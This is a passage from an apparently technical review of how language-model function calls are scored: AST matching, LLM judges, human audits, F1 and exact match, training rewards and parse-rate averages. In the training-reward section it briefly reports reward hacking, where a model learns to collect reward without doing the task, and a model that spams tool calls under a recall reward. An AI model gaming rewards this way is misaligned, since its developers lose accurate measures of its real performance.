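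A similarity matcher compares numerical representations of the two strings' meanings and accepts the pair if their similarity score is above a chosen threshold. This handles rewording, but a wrong value often shares its topic and most of its words with the right one, as "Do not pack an umbrella" does with "Pack an umbrella", so there may be no threshold that accepts correct rewordings and rejects wrong values.

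A language model used as a judge can take the user's request into account. *PluginEval* gives GPT-5.2 the request, the reference calls and the model's calls. The judge pairs functions by exact name and sets aside any pair in which one side has no arguments. For each remaining pair, it answers yes or no on whether the arguments match and gives a short reason. It must treat the reference as the only standard and may use the request only to interpret the reference. It may accept aliases, other formats and equivalent numbers, but it must compare dates strictly, so a range whose start and end dates differ does not match a single day.

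These limits are sensible because a judge without a reference could accept any call that looked plausible, but they don't guarantee that the judge is right. The judge that Agarwal and colleagues tried for *Switchcraft* often accepted values that were subtly wrong.

Using a language model as the judge can also change a benchmark's rules, even if the benchmark keeps its name. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, replaces the Berkeley checker with a language model that follows a written summary of the checker's rules. Function names must match exactly, and the number of calls must be the same. But the prompt also lets the judge accept a string for a number if the meaning is the same, and makes an exception for a missing argument that is clearly optional, so the judge has to use discretion that a program does not have. *Notation Matters* (2026), which tests compact formats for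 tool descriptions and calls, keeps the original program because it avoids the cost of a judge and gives the same verdict every time.

### AST matching

The Berkeley checker compares calls by matching their abstract syntax trees (ASTs), the structures a compiler builds when it reads code. In a function call's tree, the function name is at the root, the arguments are the branches and their values are the leaves. The tree omits spaces and line breaks, so calls that differ only in these have the same tree. Parsing a JSON call gives almost the same structure. Kavathekar and colleagues' scores compare the same parts (function names, argument names and values), although they say they left out AST analysis because it suits whole functions better than calls.

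The Berkeley group used the method before it had a leaderboard. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write calls that load machine-learning models from public collections. They parsed each output into a syntax tree, found the part that contained the call, and looked for a match in their database of 1,645 such calls. Running the code would not have shown whether an output was right, because many models can do the same job. More than 40 could classify an image, for example, and one family of them came in four configurations.

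For each entry, the database specifies which arguments to compare. When a call loads the image classifier DenseNet-121, the checker compares the repository and model names and ignores `pretrained=True` because that argument is optional. This is a poor choice, because without the argument the library returns a network with random weights, which cannot classify anything. The checker would still accept that call. Ignoring arguments just because they are optional would also mean accepting a call that omits `unit` when the user asked for Fahrenheit.

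The database also made it possible to separate hallucinations, which match no entry, from errors, which match the wrong entry. On one of the three collections, with no documentation in the prompt, 38.7% of GPT-4's calls were right, 36.6% were hallucinations and 24.7% were errors. For Gorilla, the figures were 59.1%, 7.0% and 33.9%. Training therefore removed most of the hallucinations, but Gorilla chose a wrong existing call more often than GPT-4 did, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

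The leaderboard's checker applies the idea to ordinary functions. According to Patil and colleagues, AST matching scales easily to thousands of functions, which a benchmark could hardly run one by one. The checker compares an output with both the function's description and the accepted answers, as *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, explains. Other researchers' accounts of the checker, including *APIGen* (2024) and *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), add up to these steps:

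1. Parse the output into calls. An unreadable output fails.
2. Compare the number of calls with the reference, and pair the calls.
3. Check that the function names are the same.
4. Check that each call has the required arguments.
5. Check that each value has the type that the schema demands.
6. Compare each value with the accepted values. True/false values must match directly, and lists must have the same elements in the same order.
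7. Pass the output only if every call passes.

The five outputs score quite differently here than on Argument Value Correctness. Outputs (b) and (e) fail at the second step because they have the wrong number of calls. Output (d) fails at the sixth and gets 0 instead of 0.778, and 0 better describes two forecasts for the wrong day. Output (a) passes if the parser can separate the calls from the prose. Output (c) may pass or fail, depending on whether the stored answer allows the unit to be missing.

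### Where the Berkeley checker rejects good calls

Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own checker to label calls for *Switchcraft*. They ran GPT-5.3-chat once on five datasets and scored the same outputs twice, with the Berkeley checker and with their own:

| Dataset | Outputs | Berkeley checker | New checker | Rejected only by the Berkeley checker | Rejected only by the new checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
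| Berkeley, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |

The checkers nearly agree on the Berkeley data and disagree wildly elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues went through the rejected calls and found five causes:

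- **List order.** A model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery", and the reference had them the other way round. The new checker ignores the order of a simple list.
- **Defaults.** The reference included `page=0`, the model left out `page`, and the description of the function gave 0 as the default. The new checker reads the default from the description and accepts the omission.
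- **Strings.** The model wrote "15 June" and the reference had "15th June". The new checker standardizes capitals, spaces, punctuation and timestamps. If the reference has more than one word, it also accepts any string with a similarity of at least 0.85.
- **Nested objects.** The Berkeley checker has no entry for the standard JSON type "object". When it meets one, it crashes and marks the output as wrong, even if the output is identical to the reference.
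- **Lists of lists.** The Berkeley data store accepted values in a list. If the correct value is itself a list of lists, the checker reads the inner lists as alternatives and rejects the right answer. The new checker uses the schema to tell the two apart.

The last two are software faults that produce plainly wrong verdicts. They probably account for much of the gap outside the Berkeley data. An accuracy of exactly zero on ConFETTI suggests that the checker could not handle that dataset's format at all. The lack of accepted-value lists probably matters as well. Each xLAM-60K task has only one stored answer, so the Berkeley checker can't accept alternative values as it does with the lists in its own data.

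A result from Kavathekar and colleagues, who used the same collection, also suggests that the 17.35% is misleading. Their fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a far weaker model than GPT-5.3-chat, matched the reference completely on 81% of its test tasks. Fine-tuning on the collection could have taught it the conventions of the stored answers, such as which defaults to write out, and GPT-5.3-chat had no chance to learn them. Following these conventions raises a model's score under strict matching but makes no difference to a user.

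The figures do not show that the new checker is right, however. Agarwal and colleagues built it themselves, and three of its rules can accept wrong calls:

- Ignoring the order of a list is right for keywords and wrong for coordinates. Paris is at about [48.86, 2.35], and [2.35, 48.86] is in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. The same problem affects a list that gives the start and end of a range.
- Standardizing timestamps can change the time. In one of their examples, the model's timestamp lacks the final "Z" of the reference, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the two as the same instant. In the international standard for timestamps, "Z" means universal time and a missing marker means local time. The difference hardly matters for the birth date in their example, but for a user in Paris, a reminder at 08:00Z on 12 May would arrive at 10:00.
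- The similarity threshold could let through strings that share most of their words. They report no error rate for it. When they tried similarity for another purpose, matching one request with others like it, they found that it could not separate cases that were easy to confuse.

They validated the checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries, and GPT-4o as a judge, but report no agreement figures for any of them. GPT-4o's judgments are especially weak evidence on whether the checker is too lenient, because such judges miss the same subtly wrong values that an overly lenient checker would pass.

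It is safest not to use the Berkeley checker unchanged on data from other benchmarks. On Berkeley's own data, the true accuracy of GPT-5.3-chat could be near either figure. The 2.6-point gap is small but could reorder closely ranked models.

### When the reference is wrong

A matcher cannot correct a wrong reference answer. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of the 506 reference answers (14%) in ConFETTI, whose conversations people wrote. In 21 of these, the function was right but a structured value was wrong. One reference looked up the user's checking balance when the user had asked about savings. Another scheduled a 4:20 pm US Eastern appointment for 09:20 universal time instead of 20:20.

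They also edited the conversation in 86 entries, nearly always because it mentioned a date without a year. If the user wants to fly "on the 25th of December" and the reference answer has 2023, a model that chooses another year loses the point. Altogether, 138 entries (27% of the dataset) needed a change to the answer, the conversation or both. GPT-5 picked out the suspicious answers and a person decided on each, so the review would have missed any error that GPT-5 also made.

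### A human audit of strict matching

People can check a matcher by reading the calls it rejects. Pochampally (2026) did this in *DelegationBench*, a study of when agents should ask for permission before acting. Ten models carried out short tasks with simulated tools, such as editing a calendar or deleting a file. A strict rule tested whether each call's arguments exactly matched those of the intended action. The audit covered 1,133 calls, all to the right tool, in tasks where a model could infer every argument from the text.

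The strict rule accepted 656 calls (57.9%). To find out how often it was wrong, Pochampally sampled 100 accepted and 100 rejected calls. Two reviewers separately judged whether each call did materially the same thing as the intended one, without seeing which model wrote it or what the rule had decided. Both judged all 100 accepted calls equivalent. One judged 88 of the rejected calls equivalent, and the other judged 92 equivalent.

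The reviewers estimated that 94.6% and 96.4% of the calls were good (mean 95.5%), after weighting to represent all 1,133 calls. The strict rule therefore rejected about two in five good calls. A program sorted the 477 rejected calls by type of difference and attributed 357 of them to representation alone. The reviewers confirmed nearly all of the calls sampled from that group.

Pochampally then wrote a normalized matcher that standardizes spaces, the formatting of numbers and other simple values, and the date formats given in the tools' documentation. It does not accept reworded text or a different target. It accepted 1,000 of the 1,133 calls (88.3%), and both reviewers had judged all the sampled calls among these to be equivalent. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Pochampally designed the matcher after seeing the audit, and nobody has yet labelled the 100 fresh calls set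 aside for a fairer test. Still, the matcher recovered most of the good calls with simple rules, without a similarity threshold or a judge.

The audit also covered only 200 calls, the tasks were short and synthetic, and both reviewers came from the author's own lab. The figure of about 95% describes only calls to the right tool, so it doesn't measure how often the models chose that tool.

The strict rule also affected one of the study's findings. Pochampally had asked the same models whether they would act or check with the user first. Under the strict rule, the models that were readiest to act were much less likely to write the intended call, with a rank correlation of −0.76. After correction with the reviewers' labels, the correlation was −0.24, and its 95% interval included zero. The strong correlation under the strict rule came largely from the way models formatted their arguments.

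The reviewers gave the same label to 194 of the 200 calls. They disagreed on three rewritten profile biographies and three calendar entries with redundant or conflicting times. Even careful people may therefore disagree on whether two free-text values are the same, and a matcher's result can be no more certain than their judgment.

### Choosing how strict to be

A matcher can reject good calls or accept bad ones, and the two errors affect a score unequally. Let p be the true share of good calls, r the share of good calls that the matcher rejects, and a the share of bad calls that it accepts. Then:

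- measured accuracy = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

In the audit, 95.5% of calls were good (p = 0.955). The strict rule wrongly rejected about 39% of those (r ≈ 0.39) and accepted almost none of the bad ones (a ≈ 0), which gives its score of 58%. Wrong rejections change a strong model's score more than wrong acceptances do. If 95% of its calls are good, wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones lowers the score by 4.75 points, while wrongly accepting 5% of the bad ones raises it by only 0.25.

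Let r be the share of a model's good calls that the matcher rejects, and a the share of its bad calls that it accepts. If r and a are the same for two models, the matcher multiplies the gap between their scores by 1 − r − a but leaves their order unchanged. If the rates differ, the order can change. Suppose a strict matcher accepts no bad calls but rejects some good ones for their format. A model with 90% good calls, 45% of which are rejected, scores 49.5%, while a worse model with 80% good calls, 30% of which are rejected, scores 56%.

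Wrong acceptances matter more when someone uses the verdict to decide which calls to run, or which model to trust with them. A wrong rejection leads to a retry or the use of a more expensive model, but a wrong acceptance can do lasting damage. In the trading example from *Switchcraft*, a call that sells the 150 shares instead of buying them, or that buys 1500, has one wrong argument out of four, so it scores 0.75 on Argument Value Correctness. A similarity matcher might accept "Sell at market price" for "Buy at market price", since the phrases share three of their four words and appear in the same contexts.

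Strictness therefore works best when it varies by argument, and the schema already has much of the information needed to set it. Amounts, identifiers and values from a fixed list, such as "celsius" and "fahrenheit", should match exactly after parsing. Dates should match after conversion to a standard format, with care over time zones. Lists need a note on whether order matters, which schemas seldom include. Only free text, such as the reminder's message, needs a similarity score or a judge.

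Two values can also mean the same thing to a reader but not to a program. Agarwal and colleagues give "CHI" for "Chicago" and "IL" for "Illinois" as variations that a fair checker should accept in a call that calculates sales tax. A person would understand both, but a tax function that looks up cities by their full names would find no entry for "CHI". Their similarity test would not accept either abbreviation, because it applies only when the reference has more than one word, so the stored answers would have to include them. A state-based check can show whether the function accepts a value, if the test system behaves like the real one, but a matcher cannot determine this from the text.

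A wrong value can be better than the reference value. In six of the audited calls, the model did something narrower than the intended action, comparable to moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. Both reviewers judged all six to be safer than the reference calls but not equivalent to them. A matcher should reject these calls if it is meant to measure whether the model's action matches the reference, but a developer who counted them together with errors like selling the wrong shares would learn little about the model's mistakes.

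## Scoring the whole task: F1 over calls and exact match

F1 over calls and exact match show how often a model gets a whole request right, which separate scores for function names, argument names and values do not. Both treat each call as a single unit. A call matches a reference call only if the matcher finds the same function name, argument names and values in both.

- task-level F1 = 2 × matching calls ÷ (calls in the output + calls in the reference)
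- exact-match rate = tasks with a task-level F1 of 1 ÷ all tasks

Kavathekar and colleagues call the average F1 over all tasks "Task Accuracy" and the exact-match rate "Correct Ratio". "Task Accuracy" is easy to misread, because a model that always left out one call in three, as in (b), would have a Task Accuracy of 80% without completing any task.

The table below scores the five outputs with two matchers. The strict matcher requires every argument in the reference to be present, and the other fills in the schema's defaults before comparing. Both sets of scores are for a parser that can read (a).

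| Output | Calls in output | Matching calls (strict) | F1 (strict) | F1 (defaults filled in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Prose after the calls | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| (b) Lyon missing | 2 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| (c) Unit left out | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| (d) Wrong date | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (e) Extra flight search | 4 | 3 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Under the strict matcher, (c) ties with (d), although (c) gives the user everything they asked for and (d) fetches two forecasts for the wrong day. Output (b), which leaves the task unfinished, scores far above both. Filling in the defaults raises (c) to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This raises the exact-match rate over the five outputs from 20% to 40% and the average F1 from 0.66 to 0.80.

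The two scores differ only when a task needs several calls or the model writes extra ones, because a single call is either right or wrong. In the study of small models, the two successful fine-tuned models had average F1 scores of 0.854 and 0.873 and exact-match rates of 80.7% and 83.3%. The outputs that were not exact matches therefore had an average F1 of about 0.24, so many of them probably contained no matching call.

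The average F1 can never be lower than the exact-match rate, since every exact match contributes 1 to the average and no output contributes less than 0. This gives a quick check on published figures, and one pair in the same study fails it. Without examples or fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Coder has a Task Accuracy of 1.11% and a Correct Ratio of 4.70%. Adding a string of random characters to the prompt changes these to 5.27% and 0.98%. Swapping the two Task Accuracy figures makes both pairs possible, so the table probably has them in the wrong columns. Kavathekar and colleagues reported that the random characters improved task accuracy, but if the two figures are swapped, it fell from 5.27% to 1.11%.

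Exact match also becomes harder as tasks get longer. If a model gets each call right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 73% of three-call tasks and 35% of ten-call tasks, while its average F1 stays at 0.90. In practice, errors are often linked, as in (d), where one misread date makes two calls wrong. Even so, exact-match rates from benchmarks with different task lengths are hard to compare.

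Older research on dialogue systems used close equivalents of both scores. A spoken booking system had to turn a sentence such as "find me a flight from Boston to Denver on Friday" into an intent (find a flight) and a set of slots (origin, destination and date). Researchers reported intent accuracy, the share of sentences with the right intent, and slot F1, which counts a slot as correct only if both its name and its value are right. They also reported whole-frame accuracy, the share of sentences with the intent and every slot right, which is equivalent to the exact-match rate. The older task was simpler because a sentence usually had one intent, so there were no calls to pair or put in order, and most slot values were copied from the sentence.

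### Repeated calls, averages and empty answers

Kavathekar and colleagues define their F1 over sets, in which identical calls merge. If a model writes the three reference calls and then repeats the reminder, it scores 1, although the user gets two reminders. If repeats were counted, it would score 0.857, because only three of its four calls match. The same mistake would be serious if the repeated call made a payment. Merging also hides omissions, because a model that rolls a die once when the user asked for two rolls would score 1. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools, counts repeated function names and checks that the number of calls is right. That check has a weight of 0.30, the largest among the five parts of its score.

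The way a benchmark combines its tasks can change which model comes out ahead. Researchers call the average over tasks the macro F1 and the pooled version the micro F1. Suppose a benchmark has nine tasks that need one call each and one task that needs nine, and that two models always write the right number of calls:

| Model | One-call tasks right | Calls right in the nine-call task | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
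|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Model A is better for a user who makes a typical request, but Model B gets more calls right in total because half of all the calls belong to one task. Readers can't interpret a benchmark's ranking if it reports "F1" without saying whether the score is averaged over tasks or pooled over all calls.

Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) computed both in *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*. They asked ten models to write small functions that turn a description of a pipe network into code for simulation software, and compared the calls in each function with those in a handwritten version. They also computed an F1 over arguments which, like slot F1, counts an argument as correct only if its name and value are both right. The macro and micro versions of each score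 were almost perfectly correlated, so they kept only the micro version.

This result may not carry over to other benchmarks. The two averages differ most when task lengths vary widely, and the handwritten functions probably contained similar numbers of calls because they were deliberately minimal. Calls also seem to be matched by function name alone, so the scores are more lenient than an F1 over whole calls.

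For tasks that need no call, the scorer again has to choose a value for 0/0. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) and *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which use such scores in training, both give 1 if the model makes no call and 0 if it makes any. If making no call scored 0 on these tasks instead, a perfect model would score only 0.80 on a benchmark where a fifth of the tasks need no call.

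Even with the right convention, these tasks have no partial credit. A needless flight search lowers the score on (e) by only 0.143, but it lowers the score from 1 to 0 when the functions can't do anything the user asked for. The micro F1 also gives no credit for a correct abstention, which adds nothing to the pooled totals, while every wrong call still lowers the score. Benchmarks that include such tasks should therefore use the macro F1 or report abstention separately.

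### Whether the order of calls counts

F1 over calls ignores their order. That suits the weather request, but in some tasks a call must wait for the result of another. Patel, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling*, give an example in which the user wants an assistant to summarize a PDF, add the summary to a note, and write an email to a professor with the PDF attached. This takes five calls:

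1. Open the file, which returns its path.
2. Summarize the PDF, using the path.
3. Add the summary to the note.
4. Look up the professor's email address.
5. Write the email, using the address and the path.

The assistant must look up the address before it writes the email, but not necessarily right before. Of the 120 possible orders, nine satisfy all the dependencies. A scorer that compares lists in order accepts only one of the nine, while a scorer that ignores order accepts all 120.

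A dependency graph represents exactly the constraints that matter. Each call is a point, and an arrow runs from one call to another if the second uses the first one's output. Two graphs are isomorphic if their points can be paired one to one so that the arrows correspond. Patel and colleagues count a plan as successful only if its graph is isomorphic to the reference graph and every function name and parameter is right. They take this rule from TinyAgent, an earlier project on assistants that run on personal devices. Under this rule, all nine valid orders pass, and a plan with a missing or extra call fails. The graph of the weather request has three points and no arrows, so any order passes.

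Comparing graphs also avoids false mismatches in argument values. In these plans, a call refers to an earlier result by a label such as `out_2`, meaning the output of the second call. If the model moves an independent call to the front, the labels after it shift by one, and a matcher that compares labels as text rejects a correct plan. A scorer that compares graphs can check which call each label refers to.

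However, the graph includes only dependencies in which one call uses another's output. If a user asks an assistant to back up a folder and then delete it, neither call needs the other's result, so the graph has no arrow between them and a plan that deletes the folder first would pass. A benchmark with such tasks needs to specify the order by hand or check the state of the system after the calls have run.

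How much comparing graphs matters depends on the benchmark. The TinyAgent plans average 4.5 calls and 1.9 dependencies. The plans for everyday tasks in TaskBench, which Patel and colleagues also used, average 4.1 calls and only 0.1 dependencies, so comparing their graphs is nearly the same as comparing unordered collections of calls.

### Arguments for and against partial credit

Exact match gives 0 both to (b), which completed most of the task, and to an output with no correct call. When tasks are hard, nearly every output can fail, and the exact-match rate then gives little information. Patel and colleagues tested the very small model Qwen3 0.6B with no retrieved tools. On the three sets of TaskBench plans, its success rate was 0.0%, although it chose an acceptable function at 5.5% to 12.8% of the steps. The success rate would not show any improvement in this model until it completed its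 first plans.

The argument against partial credit is that some tasks are worth nothing until they are complete. Suppose a user wants to move €500 from savings to a current account, and the bank's system needs one call to withdraw the money and another to deposit it. A model that makes only the withdrawal has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. The user is worse off than if the model had made no calls and scored 0, because the money has left one account without reaching the other.

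Average F1 has the same problem. A model that leaves every transfer half done has an average F1 of 0.67, while a model that completes 60% of the transfers and does not attempt the rest has 0.60. A bank would prefer the second model, which has an exact-match rate of 60%, compared with 0% for the first.

Patel and colleagues report a less extreme case, in which they compared two versions of a program that shortlists tools for a model. On the everyday tasks, Qwen3 0.6B chose an acceptable function at 45.9% of the steps with the first version and 23.7% with the second. Yet it completed 0.8% of the plans with the first and 6.8% with the second. Correct function choices did not complete tasks when they were scattered over many plans or followed by wrong parameters.

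In the weather request, by contrast, each call is useful alone. A user who gets the Paris forecast and the reminder has most of what they wanted. Whether partial credit makes sense depends on the task, and a benchmark could mark groups of calls that count only together, such as the withdrawal and the deposit. Without such marks, average F1 is a rough measure of how close a model comes to completing the tasks, and only the exact-match rate shows how often it completes them.

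Partial credit over calls also weights every call equally. A model that omits the umbrella reminder scores 0.80, the same as one that omits the Lyon forecast. A user might care much more about one than the other, but neither the schema nor the reference calls contain that information.

### The scores as training rewards

The choice between partial credit and exact match also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same request and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

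Exact match works poorly as a reward if the model rarely succeeds. If it completes a task 2% of the time and writes four answers, all four fail in 92% of cases. The four rewards are then equal, and the model learns nothing from them. A graded reward can usually still rank the failures, but the ranking depends on how the reward gives partial credit.

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) adds together the overlap between the function names in the output and the reference, the overlap between the argument names in each pair of output and reference calls, and one point for every correct argument value. It pairs the calls to give the highest total, then rescales that total to run from −3 to 3. A small separate reward covers the format.

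In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that this formula gives credit for arguments even when the function is wrong. The objection is sound, since a model that called an air-quality function with the city, date and unit from the Paris forecast would get 1.8 out of 3. Their own reward gives nothing for a call to the wrong function. A call to the right function gets 0.4, another 0.3 if its argument names are exactly right, and another 0.3 if its values are too.

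Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, use an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if the format is right and the calls match the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise. Applied to the five outputs, and leaving format aside, the three rewards are:

| Output | Additive reward (−3 to 3) | Gated reward (0 to 1) | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Correct calls | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
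| (b) Lyon missing | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (c) Unit left out | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (d) Wrong date | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (e) Extra flight search | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both graded rewards are higher for the wrong date than for the harmless omission, because (d), the answer with the wrong date, has every argument name in the reference. If a model wrote only these two answers to the request, training would push it towards the wrong date. Filling in the defaults before scoring would prevent this, as it does for F1.

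The three studies differ on which kind of reward trains better models. Qian and colleagues trained three small models on 4,000 examples and tested them on the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard. The models' overall scores were 46.2%, 53.0% and 44.1% with a graded reward, and 36.7%, 51.4% and 36.0% with a reward that gave credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls matched.

The reasons for the gain seem to differ between models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest, accuracy on one main group of function-calling tasks hardly changed (78.0% against 76.4%), but correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 12.2% under the all-or-nothing reward. For Llama-3.2-3B, abstention was the same under both rewards, but accuracy on the function-calling tasks fell from 74.4% to 52.0% under the all-or-nothing reward.

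Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 70,000 examples and tested it on the leaderboard's single-turn tasks. The model scored 84.8% with the all-or-nothing reward, 83.7% with added partial credit for a correct format, and 82.6% with further credit for the right function names. On the tasks that came from real users, the drop was larger, from 80.4% with the all-or-nothing reward to 76.6% with both kinds of partial credit. They attribute the lower scores to reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward without doing the task.

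The two experiments gave partial credit in quite different ways, though. Zhang and colleagues gave 0.2 for the format and 0.2 for the function names but nothing for partly correct arguments, so a model could earn partial credit only for the easiest parts of a call. Qian and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised the weight of format to match that of correctness, which lowered the overall scores of all three models.

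Liu and colleagues compared the rewards under the same conditions, using Qwen2.5-7B and the 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues had used. On the third version of the leaderboard, the all-or-nothing reward gave 53.9%, the additive reward 57.7% and the gated reward 59.6%. They also ran a test on API-Bank, this time adding their method for choosing training examples. Credit for function names alone gave 64.2%, about the same as the all-or-nothing reward (64.8%). Adding credit for argument names raised the score to 69.5%, and adding credit for values raised it to 72.2%. This is the best evidence that partial credit helps when it extends to the hard parts of a call, although the researchers were testing their own reward.

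*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a more general explanation. In its experiments, an output had to meet two requirements, and a partial reward gave 0.5 for each. If the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with an all-or-nothing reward. In some cases, though, it learned quickly with partial credit and not at all with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two requirements were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In a function call, getting the name right is usually much easier than getting the values right, so either reward could work better.

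The case for penalizing extra calls is clearer than the case for any particular form of partial credit. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions with a reward based only on recall over calls. The model learned to call nearly everything, making 18.3 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of cases it reached its call limit without answering. Its recall over tools was 98.3%, but its F1 was 32.8%. With F1-based rewards, which include precision, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of what was needed, and F1 over tools reached 95.4%.

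The gated reward of Liu and colleagues also ignores extra calls, so (e) gets full marks. Their model did not show this behaviour on the benchmarks, perhaps partly because they also penalized it for drifting too far from the original model. The additive reward lowers the credit for an extra function name but not for a repeated call to the same function, so a duplicate reminder would still get 3.00. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* subtracts 0.1 for each call beyond the number in the reference, so (e) would get 0.9.

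A graded reward can still reserve full marks for a perfect result. *StateForge* (2026) does this for changes in the state of a system. Its reward is M ÷ (N + U), where N is the number of changes the task requires, M is the number of those the model made correctly, and U is a weighted count of changes it should not have made. The reward is 1 only if every required change is right and there are no others. In the bank example, a withdrawal without a deposit would get 0.5, so the formula still gives partial credit where the user would want none. It also counts only changes, so on the weather request it would score the reminder but neither forecast.

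The matcher's mistakes also affect training. *One Policy Is Enough* tried adding a reward for reproducing the tools' numerical results exactly. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the reference, and training became less stable. Using one scoring function for both training and evaluation can hide a similar problem. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* does this on purpose so that the two agree exactly, but the evaluation score can then rise just because the model has learned to write out default values. A second matcher, used only for evaluation, would show how much of the gain is real.

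## What happens to outputs that cannot be parsed

The scores for function names, argument names, values and whole tasks all need calls that a program can read. When an output doesn't parse, the scorer can leave it out of the average or count it as zero. Suppose a strict parser reads the five outputs for the weather request and rejects (a) because prose follows the calls. If the scorer fills in defaults, only (c) of the other four matches the reference exactly. The exact-match rate is then 25% if the scorer drops (a) and 20% if it counts (a) as zero.

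Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. On one task, Gemma-4 gave an answer that could be parsed for only two of 1,000 questions, and both answers were right. The benchmark dropped the answers it couldn't parse, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Counting them as wrong gives a score of 0.2%.

### Two averages and the parse rate

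An average over the parsable outputs alone is a conditional average, and an average that counts failures as zero is an unconditional one:

- conditional average = total score of the parsable outputs ÷ number of parsable outputs
- unconditional average = total score of the parsable outputs ÷ number of all outputs
- unconditional average = parse rate × conditional average

*Answering Without Arriving* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about simulated surroundings. Of 800 responses, 128 parsed, and 54 of those were correct. The parse rate is 16.0%, and the conditional accuracy, which counts only responses that parsed, is 42.2%. Their product is the unconditional accuracy over all 800 responses, 6.75%.

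The unconditional average counts unparsable outputs as zero, so it can never exceed the parse rate. The conditional average leaves them out, so it can exceed the parse rate, but it is undefined if nothing parses. The two differ by at most the share of unparsable outputs, which is one percentage point at a parse rate of 99%. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compared dropping unparsable answers with replacing them with random ones. The results differed by less than half a point for all 15 models, because only nine of the 240 runs had a failure rate above 5%.

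*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of voice assistants that call tools, defines tool accuracy as the share of tasks needing a call on which the model named the right tool. A conditional score gives the share of calls to the right tool whose arguments were all correct. If a model names the right tool on 80 of 100 such tasks and gets 60 calls completely right, the scores are 80% and 75%. Multiplying them gives 60%, the share of tasks with a correct call. Malformed calls count as failures unless the scorer can still recover the tool's name.

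### Six scores from one study

*Small Models, Big Tasks* is a good test case because it reports the parse rate and five later scores for the same models. Kavathekar and colleagues chose five models of 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters from a ranking of coding ability: DeepSeek-Coder, Phi-3-mini, Phi-2, StarCoder2 and Stable Code. Each model answered 5,000 requests from the xLAM collection with instructions alone (zero-shot), with three worked examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. The researchers then repeated every test with a string of random characters added to the request. They call this prompt injection, though the term usually refers to hidden instructions.

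Only DeepSeek-Coder produced parsable output in every setting. Phi-3-mini produced a useful number of parsable outputs only after fine-tuning, and the other three models never did. Fine-tuning made DeepSeek-Coder less sensitive to the random characters, which lowered its exact-match rate from 46.8% to 33.8% when it was given examples, but only from 80.7% to 78.7% after fine-tuning.

### Which average the study reports

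The later scores that Kavathekar and colleagues report fit averages over all outputs much better than averages over parsable outputs, although they write that they compute these scores only for parsable outputs. DeepSeek-Coder, run zero-shot on a phone-type device, had a parse rate and a function selection score of 0.40. Both were 0.60 with examples, and they were 0.41 and 0.407 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Phi-3-mini had 0.39 and 0.38. An average over only parsable outputs would not be expected to follow the parse rate so closely. Models with no parsable output also have zeros for the later scores, where such an average would be undefined. The text and the figures agree if the scorer examined only the parsable outputs but divided by the number of all outputs.

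The zero-shot results for DeepSeek-Coder need a further correction. The mean F1 scores for the runs with and without random characters were probably swapped, because one of them is lower than the exact-match rate. The function selection and argument value scores also seem to have been swapped between the two runs. In the run with random characters, they are published as 7.23% and 6.14%, although only 1.40% of the outputs parsed. Dividing by the parse rate would give a function selection score of 516%.

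After the three swaps, parse rate is the highest score in both runs, followed in order by function selection, argument names, argument values, mean F1 and exact match. DeepSeek-Coder's scores have the same order in all seven of its other tests, including those on the phone-type device. The swaps also remove the improvements that Kavathekar and colleagues saw with random characters, and all six scores fall by about four-fifths.

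The swaps are an inference from the arithmetic. The study's project page repeats the original zero-shot figures, but the researchers have released their code and data, so a new run could settle the question. The table also contains an error that no swap would fix. With three examples, Phi-3-mini has a parse rate of 0.00% and an exact-match rate of 0.10%, which would mean that five unparsable outputs matched the reference exactly.

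### What the parse rate hides

If the published scores are unconditional, dividing them by the parse rate gives the conditional averages. The table shows both for DeepSeek-Coder without random characters, using the swapped zero-shot figures for function selection, argument values and mean F1:

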